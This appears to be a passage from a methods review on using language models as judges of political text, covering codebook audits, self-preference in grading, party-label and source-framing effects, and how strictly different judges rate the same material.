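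A high score is weaker evidence, because it means that a cheap model labels clear posts the way three expensive models do. Haman argues that the unanimity rule leaves only posts whose correct label is unambiguous, but Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9 percent of the items on which they all agreed. The top five models also all come from Google and OpenAI, whose models wrote the posts and were two of the three jurors. They may be the best coders, but the benchmark cannot rule out that they score well because they share habits with the jury. Haman describes the labels as a documented reference procedure and does not present them as proof that models match trained human coders.

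The unanimity rule would do more harm in an evaluation of political bias, because the answers it drops are often the ones in dispute. If three judges pass 900 of 1,000 answers unanimously, fail 40 unanimously and split on 60, dropping the split answers gives a bias rate of 4.3 percent. Counting every answer that at least one judge failed gives 10 percent.

### Tai and Li's codebook audit

Voting and juries produce a label without showing why the coders disagreed. Tai and Li propose an audit to find out why and revise the codebook where it is the cause. The audit needs two separate sets of human-labeled texts, one for diagnosis and one for testing the revisions.

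1. The researcher has the model code the first set and looks for problem categories. A category qualifies if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if the model uses it far too often or too rarely.
2. The researcher tabulates the model's labels against the reference labels to see which categories it confuses.
3. For each common confusion, the researcher reads five to ten of the texts alongside the codebook and decides what caused the disagreement.
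4. The researcher rewrites a codebook entry only if the same repairable fault appears in most of those texts, and makes one change at a time.
5. The model codes the second set with the old and new wording. The researcher does not use these results to make further changes.

The third step requires the most judgment. Tai and Li distinguish four causes, which the entry for "delegitimizes a political opponent" can illustrate:

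| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The judge flags "She's the worst governor we've ever had", although the entry excludes attacks on competence. | Keep the rule and improve the prompt or the model. |
| Faulty reference label | The judge passes that post, but a human coder had flagged it. | Record the problem and leave the codebook alone. |
| Codebook defect | "These people shouldn't be allowed to vote" contains a sentence that calls for "yes", but the target is unknown, which calls for "unclear". | State which rule comes first, since the definition requires an identifiable opponent. |
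| Open substantive question | A writer wants a senator banned from office for life for taking foreign money, and the definition does not settle whether that counts. | Ask someone with expertise to decide and justify the new rule. |

Researchers who treat every disagreement with a human label as a model error usually adjust the prompt until the scores improve. When the human label is wrong, this leads the model to repeat the mistake.

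Tai and Li tried the audit with Llama 3.3 70B on two published codebooks. In the first, which sorts reports of violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, the model did worst on "other". One reason was that the entry for assassination covered any body found "with bullet wounds or other marks of violence and/or torture", even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. The researchers changed the entry to require some sign that the victim was singled out, and replaced the vague definition of "other" with a list of cases where it applies.

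The second codebook, Hunter's, covers how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions. Llama labeled 70 statements "descriptive", but 29 of them had a different reference label. Tai and Li traced this to the codebook's conflicting rules for statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. Their revision makes such a statement descriptive only if it credits no specific actor.

The second sets contained 1,045 reports and 321 statements, and the F1 scores changed as follows:

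| Codebook | Category | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| | Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| | Average of all 12 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| European Union | Credit-sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| | Credit-claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| | Blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| | Average of all 4 | 0.651 | 0.679 |

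Sampling error would not easily explain the gains for "other", riot and credit-sharing. The riot entry had not changed, but the model put fewer riots under "other" than before.

The European result is less favourable than its average suggests. Llama found 67 percent of the descriptive statements with the old wording and 59 percent with the new. These statements make up about 60 percent of Hunter's full collection but less than a third of the test set. The revision improves the average across categories, but by these figures it would slightly reduce the share of labels in the full collection that match the original coders'.

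A revision that improves one model's coding can improve or worsen another's. The Pakistan revisions, developed with Llama, also improved Gemma's scores for "other" and "riot". But when Tai and Li wrote a rule to correct Gemma's handling of jointly claimed credit, Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing rose by 0.044 and Llama's fell by 0.029.

Attributing causes is itself a coding decision, and a second reviewer might disagree. Tai and Li blamed one confusion in the Pakistan data on inconsistent reference labels, because near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts were labeled sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. But in the six examples they print, every airstrike is labeled an attack on combatants and every ground demolition an attack on civilians. The original coders may have followed a rule that is missing from the codebook, in which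 case the codebook is at fault. The audit would be more convincing if two people attributed the causes independently.

Higher scores on the second set show only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li acknowledge that people would have to apply both versions of the codebook to show that the new one is more reproducible. The second set must also be large enough to contain the error in question. Their rule of thumb is 8/p texts from the affected category, where *p* is the share of those texts with the error. An error that affects 8 percent of biased answers requires about 100 biased answers, and one that affects 1 percent requires 800.

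### Disagreement as data

Some disagreement will remain after any audit. Computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that researchers should keep it. In their work on medical texts, annotators often disagreed because a sentence was ambiguous or a category was vague. A single final label discards that information, so they proposed recording the distribution of annotators' labels. Haman cites later work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people still disagreed about what a sentence implied after the researchers added context and collected more ratings.

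In political evaluations, a majority label can hide substantial disagreement among coders. If 40 of every 100 coders find each of a model's answers biased, the majority label is still "not biased" every time, and the model gets a perfect score. The average share of coders who find an answer biased would be a better measure.

The practical objection to keeping every label is that an evaluation must still report a figure. A company has to decide whether a model is ready for release, and a social scientist needs a value for each text to test a hypothesis. Keeping every label also risks mistaking careless coding and vague rules for differences of opinion. Clearer rules can remove much of that disagreement, as they did for the Cold War texts that Nakamura and colleagues recoded.

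These objections are good reasons to repair the codebook first, but they do not make a majority vote necessary. An evaluator can report the average share of coders who flagged an answer, or give a range, as Nakamura and colleagues propose for ambiguous texts. In the example where three judges split on 60 of 1,000 answers, the evaluator could report that between 4 and 10 percent of answers were biased, depending on how many judges must agree. If a competing model scored between 5 and 9 percent, the evaluator would have little basis for ranking the two.

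A range based on model judges may not reflect how divided people are. Nakamura and colleagues found that models tended to disagree on the same texts as people, but in Kohli's larger test the correlation between model and human disagreement was only 0.30. Human readers could therefore disagree sharply about some of the 900 answers that all three judges passed, and the evaluator could only find out by asking people.

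## Self-preference: when the judge grades its own answers

A judge's verdicts are harder to trust when the judge also wrote some of the answers, as in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's political evaluations. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

A judge that ranks its own answers first is not necessarily biased, because its answers may be the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B may still have favoured itself when it ranked its own answers above only 18.8 percent of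 the competing ones, because the other judges placed those answers even lower.

### Separating preference from quality

One way to remove the effect of quality is to compare the judge with a trusted standard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the result the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" one:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

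If anything, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when it compared them with those of Llama-3.1-70B. It chose its own 52.3 percent of the time, but the gold win rate was 54.5 percent, so its DBG score, the difference between the two, was −2.2 points. Llama chose Qwen's answers in 50.0 percent of the same pairs, so comparing only the two models' choices would make Qwen seem to favour itself.

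Chen and colleagues assume that a judge's choice depends on the quality gap between the two answers, δ, plus a bias towards its own, b:

probability of choosing its own answer = σ(δ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick its own answer with probability σ(δ), and the DBG score is the average difference between the judge's actual probability and this one. In this model, the same bias changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. A bias of 0.4 raises a judge's win rate from 50 to 60 percent if the two answers are equally good, but only from 95 to 97 percent if its own answer is much better (δ = 3). Self-preference therefore matters most in comparisons between the leading models, whose answers tend to be close in quality.

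A gold standard is hard to find. Chen and colleagues used the combined verdicts of three other models and checked them against human annotators on 100 pairs. The overall win rates were similar, at 66 percent according to the models and 63 percent according to the annotators, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs. That gives a kappa of about 0.43, which is weak support for treating the models' verdicts as a gold standard.

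The other approach does without a gold standard and compares judges with one another on the same answer. Ansari and colleagues use two versions:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Answer Score Bias = score from the model that wrote the answer − average score from the other judges

A positive result means self-preference for both scores and ranks, because the best answer has rank 1. The two measures can disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This is probably because Terra gives low scores to all answers, which doesn't affect its ranks because every judge has to use each rank exactly once.

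Bias evaluations usually report pass rates, which do depend on how lenient the judge is. They need a second subtraction:

self-preference = (judge − other judges, on its own answers) − (judge − other judges, on everyone else's answers)

Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of its own answers and the other judges pass 85 percent of them, a difference of 10 points. If the judge also passes 90 percent of other models' answers and the other judges pass 82 percent of those, then 8 of the 10 points are general leniency and 2 are self-preference.

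### How large the effect is, and in which direction

All eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' study favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In most political coding, a judge applies written criteria to one text at a time rather than ranking eight answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested the use of written criteria, with a yes-or-no verdict on each. It found self-preference even when the criteria were precise enough for a computer program to check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as to pass failed code from unrelated models. The ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97 percent of all the criteria correctly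 and the comparison is between small error rates.

Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. After they corrected for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five models gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself about 1.5 more, and Llama 4 Maverick slightly less. A bonus as large as GPT-5's would exceed the difference in political bias that OpenAI reported between its GPT-5 models and its older ones, which was about 3% of the scale. The medical result may not carry over to politics, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules out a similar bonus there.

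Some judges underrate their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers to everyday questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored the answers in each pair as equally good. The researchers counted how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of the order, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured itself most, choosing its own answer 74 percent of the time against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated itself most, at 19 percent against 42 percent.

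That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's choice of Sonnet 4.5 as its political grader. But GPT-5-Chat and Gemini judged which answers were "equally good", and if they overrate Claude's answers, a fair Claude judge would seem to be underrating itself. The direction of the bias also varies with the task, since Sonnet 4.5 slightly favoured itself on HealthBench. It varied among earlier models too. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o scored itself 38 percent lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-flash scored itself 90 percent higher.

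Stronger judges are not reliably fairer. Chen and colleagues found that the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion, but very small models may be unable to judge. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 5 percent of the time and it judges at random, it will choose them 50 percent of the time. Its DBG score will be the difference, 45, even though it has no preference for its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues estimated in 2026 that about 90 percent of the self-preference in their tests came from this kind of uncertainty. Among models that can judge well, Yang and colleagues found that greater ability was not associated with less bias and was sometimes associated with more.

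### Familiar text, self-recognition and authorship labels

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that models that were better at recognizing their own writing also preferred it more strongly. But a judge may prefer its own writing without recognizing it, if it favours text it can easily predict.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family, using four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge graded its own text. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the related judge than from the other three. The answers were also more predictable to the related judge, which on average gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Adding this predictability to the statistical model shrank the estimated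 family effect by 61 percent. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the preference, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely linked to self-recognition and length than to predictability.

Experiments suggest that style contributes to self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both, presumably because their writing became more alike.

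*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without using written answers. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could tell which of the ten models had made one about half the time. But judges who did not know the source showed no self-preference after the researchers corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This result depends partly on leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten included, the main analysis showed a small self-preference of 0.18 points.

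Chae and colleagues found a different result when they told the judges who had made a selection. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model". The true source made no difference. For six of the ten judges, the "your own" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the first effect, and GPT-5.5 showed only the second. In a follow-up with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score.

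Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they labelled the answers with the real model names. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This may be because the label "this is yours" explicitly identifies an answer as the model's own, while a model shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect it with itself.

### Anthropic's rubric in 16 languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) directly measured self-preference on political answers. They had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, such as immigration and healthcare, in 16 languages. A judge then applied Anthropic's even-handedness rubric to pairs of passages and decided whether the model had favored the "pro" side, the "con" side or neither.

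To choose the judge, the researchers compared three candidates: Command-A from the Canadian company Cohere, Gemini-3-Flash from Google and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI. All three were also among the 11 models under test. They graded the same 2,419 pairs, of which each had written about 220. The researchers compared the share of its own pairs that each judge called even-handed with the average share from the other two judges:

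| Judge | Difference on its own pairs (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A | +12.9 | +9.9 to +16.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.23 | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.45 | −1.4 to 0.0 |

Amayuelas and colleagues rejected Command-A partly because of this result. If Cohere had used its own model as the only grader, it would have reported a much better score than outside judges would have given.

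The figures do not correct for each judge's overall leniency, however. Across all the pairs, Gemini rated 85.9 percent even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini 97.2 percent, with Command-A in between. Command-A was therefore at most 5.7 points more lenient than the average of the other two. Leniency may account for somewhat more on Command-A's own pairs, because Gemini failed an unusually large share of them, but probably not for all 12.9 points.

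Gemini's difference of −0.45 points amounts to one pair in 222. Nearly all of its pairs passed under every judge, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. The audit shows that Gemini's own score was not inflated in this study, but it does not show that Gemini would judge its own answers fairly if they were worse. GPT-5.4-mini was the most lenient judge overall but no more lenient than the others on its own pairs, so it may have underrated itself once its general leniency is taken into account.

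The judges agreed poorly with one another. Cohen's kappa was 0.61 between Command-A and GPT-5.4-mini, 0.28 between Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.20 between Command-A and Gemini, all below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed mainly because Gemini was stricter. Gemini passed 85.9 percent of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2 percent, so their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.30. It came close to that maximum because Gemini failed nearly every pair that GPT-5.4-mini failed, though Gemini failed about five times as many in all.

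The judges also rated how far each answer complied with the request, on a five-level scale. Gemini's and GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated at 0.73, but Command-A's correlated negatively with both (−0.35 and −0.49) because it had applied the scale backwards. A researcher who used only Command-A could have drawn the opposite conclusion about which side the models refused.

The researchers looked at why Gemini was stricter than GPT-5.4-mini. In 258 pairs, Gemini rated the model as more helpful to the pro side, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the treatment as equal. The researchers reviewed 12 of these pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In a typical case, the model argued for a policy when asked to. When asked for the case against it, the model listed the arguments and rebutted each one, or wrote a balanced overview instead. GPT-5.4-mini passed such pairs because both answers contained substantial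 text. GPT-5 had made a similar choice in Anthropic's original evaluation.

The review favoured Gemini in 11 of 12 disagreements. This is good evidence about how to read the rubric, but the sample is so small that the true share could be as low as about 62 percent. The 12 cases covered only 12 of the 111 combinations of language and topic in which the judges disagreed this way. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that their review is weaker evidence than independent human grading, which they did not do for this part of the study.

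Gemini, the chosen judge, rated 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs uneven. That rate depended on the judge, since GPT-5.4-mini rated only 2.8 percent of the shared sample uneven. With both judges, gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs, and the models usually helped the pro side more (11.5 times as often as the con side, according to Gemini). "Pro" means the side in favour of whatever phrase the prompt used, such as "environmental policies" or "migration flows", so it doesn't correspond to one party or ideology.

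The researchers support the second finding with evidence other than the even-handedness verdicts. The models hedged more when arguing the con side, but Gemini graded the hedging too, so this evidence still depends on the judge. Refusals are better evidence because the researchers found them with a list of phrases and checked them by hand. Models refused con requests 2.86 times as often as pro requests, though most of the refusals came from three of the 11 models.

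### Hidden authorship and outside judges

Hiding who wrote an answer is easy and prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, but it does little to reduce other self-preference. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' main test did not know who wrote the answers, and all of them still favoured their own. Changing the rubric does not fully solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues found about the same self-preference with and without a rubric. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5 percent on average.

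A more thorough solution is to use a judge from a company that made none of the models under test. A different model from the same company is not enough, because Awuni and colleagues found that judges can also favour models from their own family. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Poli-Bias*. They asked seven open-weight models to analyse invented international conflicts, then swapped the countries and asked again. None of the seven came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 graded how unevenly each model treated the two versions on a scale from 0 to 15.

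This design removes self-preference, but the scores still depend on the judge. The seven models scored between 2.87 and 4.96 on conflicts between countries with real tensions. When GLM-4.7, from another uninvolved company, regraded the answers, it scored every model higher, by 1.52 to 2.17 points. Changing the judge therefore moved the scores by about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93, and 19 of 21 statistical comparisons led to the same conclusion with either judge. An outside judge can therefore support a ranking like this one, but readers can tell little from a score of 4 unless they know which model graded it.

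Abboud and colleagues also compared both judges with two human annotators on 50 pairs of answers. On the randomly drawn half, the annotators agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.81, while Claude agreed with them at 0.69 and GLM at 0.66. On all 50, including pairs chosen as likely to cause disagreement, agreement with the annotators fell to 0.50 for Claude and 0.33 for GLM.

It is also hard to guarantee that a judge is uninvolved. Pombal and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that judges favour models trained on text those judges generated. A model from another company may have been trained on the judge's outputs, and outsiders usually can't check.

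An evaluation that compares models from all the leading companies may leave no strong model from an outside company to serve as judge. The evaluator can instead use several judges and discard the grades each gives to its own family, but if some judges are stricter than others, this favors the strictest judge's own model. Suppose three equally good models grade one another, and judge A passes 80 percent of all answers, judge B 90 percent and judge C 100 percent. Model A, graded only by B and C, scores 95 percent, while model C, graded only by A and B, scores 85 percent. The evaluator has to subtract each judge's average leniency before comparing the models.

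### Averaged panels

Many evaluators keep every judge's grades and average them. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had eight models play roles in political dilemmas and placed their answers on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). The score is the average from three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which had shown different political leanings in early tests. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that Claude was both a judge and a model under test. Grok and GPT models were also among the eight, so three of the models had a judge from their own model family.

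Averaging scores across judges reduces the effect of a judge's bias towards its own answers but does not remove it. If one of three judges overrates its own pass rate by 12.9 points, as Command-A may have done, the average is still 4.3 points too high. That would be enough to reorder the top four models in Anthropic's evaluation, which scored between 94 and 97 percent. On a scale of political lean, neither end is better, so it is unclear which way self-preference would push the scores.

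Khetan and Khetan report kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 between their judges and infer that no single judge dominates the results. These values are high, although the version of kappa they use penalizes small disagreements only lightly. But the kappas pool all the answers, and judges can agree well overall even if each one scores its own model differently. To check for this, the evaluator would need to publish each judge's scores for each model. A table of three judges by eight models would show whether Claude's scores for Claude stand out.

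Larger panels have the same limits. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Awuni and colleagues found that varying which families were on the panel changed 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

A panel cannot correct a preference that all its members share. Zhang and colleagues warn that pulling judges towards their consensus could reinforce such a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example from personality ratings. Model judges' ratings of how a model behaved tended to match the model's self-description, while human ratings of the same text did not. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that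 the self-descriptions were accurate.

### When people wrote the text

A judge that codes speeches or news articles has no answers of its own to favour, so self-preference in the strict sense cannot occur, but the causes of self-preference may still affect the labels. If judges prefer text they can easily predict, they may rate a post in standard prose as more reasonable than one that makes the same argument in slang or dialect. The risk should be greatest for evaluative categories such as "well argued" or "extreme". For a descriptive category such as an article's topic, a preference for the writing doesn't favour any particular label.

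Length can have a similar effect. In the personality study, model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People evidently meant something else by "verbose", perhaps that the length wasn't justified. A judge that relies on length this way could code long editorials differently from short posts for reasons that aren't in the codebook.

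Some of the text being coded may also be written by a model. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which medical judges favoured AI-written answers over human ones, largely because of the answers' length and wording. A collection of political posts may include some that campaigns drafted with a chatbot, and a judge could treat those more favourably. Researchers also introduce model-written text themselves, as in the manifesto study by Benoit and colleagues, where the models scored summaries that they and the other models had written. Self-preference had less opportunity to affect those scores because the models were placing parties on a scale, not rating the quality of the summaries.

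A model also judges its own work when a researcher asks it to choose between its earlier label and a human coder's. The results from Chae and colleagues suggest that describing one of the labels as the model's own could influence its choice. The researcher can present both labels without saying where they came from, or leave the decision to a person.

Researchers can test for a preference for familiar text by adapting Chen and colleagues' rewriting experiment. A model would rewrite a sample of posts in a uniform style, people would check that the political meaning is unchanged, and the judge would code both versions. If the judge labels the original post "extreme" but not the rewritten one, it is responding to the style.

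## Party labels, named sources and the judge's own slant

A coder who reads a party manifesto usually knows which party wrote it. If the coder expects that party to oppose immigration, a vague sentence about "managing" immigration may look hostile, and the coder's label will then partly reflect the party's reputation. Anyone who uses these labels to compare parties needs to know how much of the difference comes from the coder's expectations.

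### An experiment with Austrian manifestos

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, measured how party labels affect human coders. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed the party names, and gave them all to each of ten coders with new labels assigned at random. A statement could be labelled with the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party, or no party. The coders decided whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration and multiculturalism, or neutral or unclear.

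Because the labels were assigned at random, any consistent difference in codes between them had to come from the coders. The Green label multiplied the odds of a more positive code by about 2.6, and the Freedom Party label roughly halved them. The two centrist labels had no detectable effect. The original study's abstract reports the opposite effect for the Freedom Party label, saying that it made coders less likely to choose the anti-immigration category. But Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) reanalysed the original data in *LLMs as annotators* and found that the label made the codes more negative. The coders seem to have relied on party labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

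### The same statements, coded by models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers then gave the statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded every statement under all five conditions, in a fresh session each time, and repeated the exercise ten times. Compared with no label, the party names changed the share of statements in each category by these amounts, in percentage points:

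| Label | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The People's Party label also made the codes more negative, though the effect was small and clear only after the researchers controlled for the content of each statement.

The models coded the same 200 statements as positive more often under the Green label than under the Freedom Party label, by about 30 points. A researcher using these models to compare the two parties could therefore find a large gap even if their manifestos were identical.

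Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influence models more than people, but their evidence, though good, is not as strong as it looks. With the Freedom Party label, the two OpenAI models were about 25 points more likely than the human coders to choose "negative", but they were also more negative than the humans without a label. The models were also more consistent, which makes an effect of the same size stand out more in this kind of statistical analysis. The centrist labels provide stronger evidence. With the Social Democratic label, GPT-4o changed 18 percent of its ratings from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative, while the human coders' changes went both ways at similar rates.

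Consistency across runs did not mean agreement with the human coders. The Llama models were almost perfectly consistent across the ten runs, and the OpenAI models somewhat less so, but the best alphas against the human coders were only 0.56 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for GPT-4o, below Krippendorff's lower limit. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also differed by party label. Its alpha was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democratic label and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party label.

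When told to disregard the party, the models still coded statements with the Green and Social Democratic labels more positively, and by a slightly larger margin than under the original instructions. Deleting the party's name is safer than asking a model to ignore it.

The effect depended on the topic. When the researchers added party labels to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, the choice of party made no systematic difference. A model can only fill in a party's position if it has learned to expect one. Immigration is therefore close to a worst case, but researchers tend to be most interested in topics like it. All four models date from before 2025, and current judges may respond less, or differently, to party names. An evaluator can easily check this by swapping the labels on a few hundred of the texts under study.

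### Statements from "a person from China"

A source's nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 percent, once with no source and nine times with different sources, including "a person", people from three countries, and various language models.

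Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drops were on international relations, where, compared with giving no source, average agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In one extreme case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China".

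DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 responded similarly to an argument for universal public healthcare, scoring it 95 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale argue that the scores reflected whether the statement suited the speaker, which nobody had asked the models to assess, rather than hostility to a nationality.

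These figures come from agreement ratings rather than coding, so they are not error rates for a judge with a codebook. They do show that the effect of a source can go in either direction. In the Austrian experiment, a party name moved the code towards what people expect of that party, whereas here statements that went against expectations of their source received lower agreement ratings. A researcher therefore can't correct for source effects by assuming that they always favour one side.

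The two researchers also found that the models agreed with more than 90 percent of the statements when no source was given. They concluded that talk of ideological conflict between models is premature. But the models had written the statements themselves, and most were moderate. Even without a source, DeepSeek's agreement on Taiwan, the most divisive topic, averaged 92 percent with its own statements and 56 percent with Grok 2's.

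### When a party label is legitimate context

A party label can also help a coder get the meaning right. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants". If a left-wing party says this, it probably means helping immigrants, and if a far-right party says it, it probably means having fewer of them. Voters would use the party's name to interpret the sentence. A coder who can't see the name has little choice but to code the sentence "unclear".

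This is a good argument when the researcher wants to know what a statement meant to its audience, provided the coder's beliefs about the party are right. That is hard to check when the coder is a model, because researchers cannot inspect what it learned about each party in training, and the next version may have learned something different.

The argument against masking names fails when the study is about differences between the sources. Suppose the Freedom Party softened its immigration policy between two elections. A judge that codes its vaguer sentences as hostile because of the party's name would understate the change and might miss it. Masking the name is right here, even though it produces more "unclear" codes.

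Masking is most harmful when the category depends on who is speaking. In Hunter's codebook for European Union summits, "The deal succeeded because of Germany's proposal" is credit-claiming if the German chancellor said it, but not if the French president did. The entry for "delegitimizes a political opponent" also requires a coder to know who the writer's opponents are. In such cases a researcher can often hide the name but keep the role, for instance by replacing "the Social Democrats" with "the governing party". Masking also fails if a slogan or a leader's name in the text reveals the source.

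If it is unclear whether the judge should see the source of each text, it can code the texts both with and without the source. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release on the Germani and Spitale study, recommends this comparison. If 10 of 1,000 labels change, the choice hardly matters. If 200 change, the researcher has to decide which version measures the concept and explain why. Human coders who supply the reference labels should see the same version as the judge.

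### Judges that differ in strictness

Judges also apply different standards to the same text. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four judges rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 government members from around the world. Each politician had an article in Wikipedia and one in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. The judges used a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor", with neutral in the middle. The shares they rated as biased in either direction were very different:

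| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |

All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. As with the scores in *Poli-Bias*, the comparison is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Claude rated most Wikipedia articles on politicians as biased, while DeepSeek rated nearly all of them as neutral. Replacing a single judge would therefore change the averages Vlahos and colleagues report, which are 39 percent for Grokipedia and 29.7 percent for Wikipedia.

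Claude's gap is by far the largest in percentage points, but not in relative terms. Claude found 30 percent more biased articles in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, while Mistral and DeepSeek found over 50 percent more.

Krippendorff's alpha for the four judges was 0.40, well below the level needed for even tentative conclusions. The researchers stress that 88 percent of ratings were within one point of each other. But "neutral" and "biased in favor" are one point apart, so judges who disagree about whether an article is biased at all can still count as nearly matching. The team did not compare the judges with human coders, so nobody knows whether Claude is too strict or DeepSeek too lenient.

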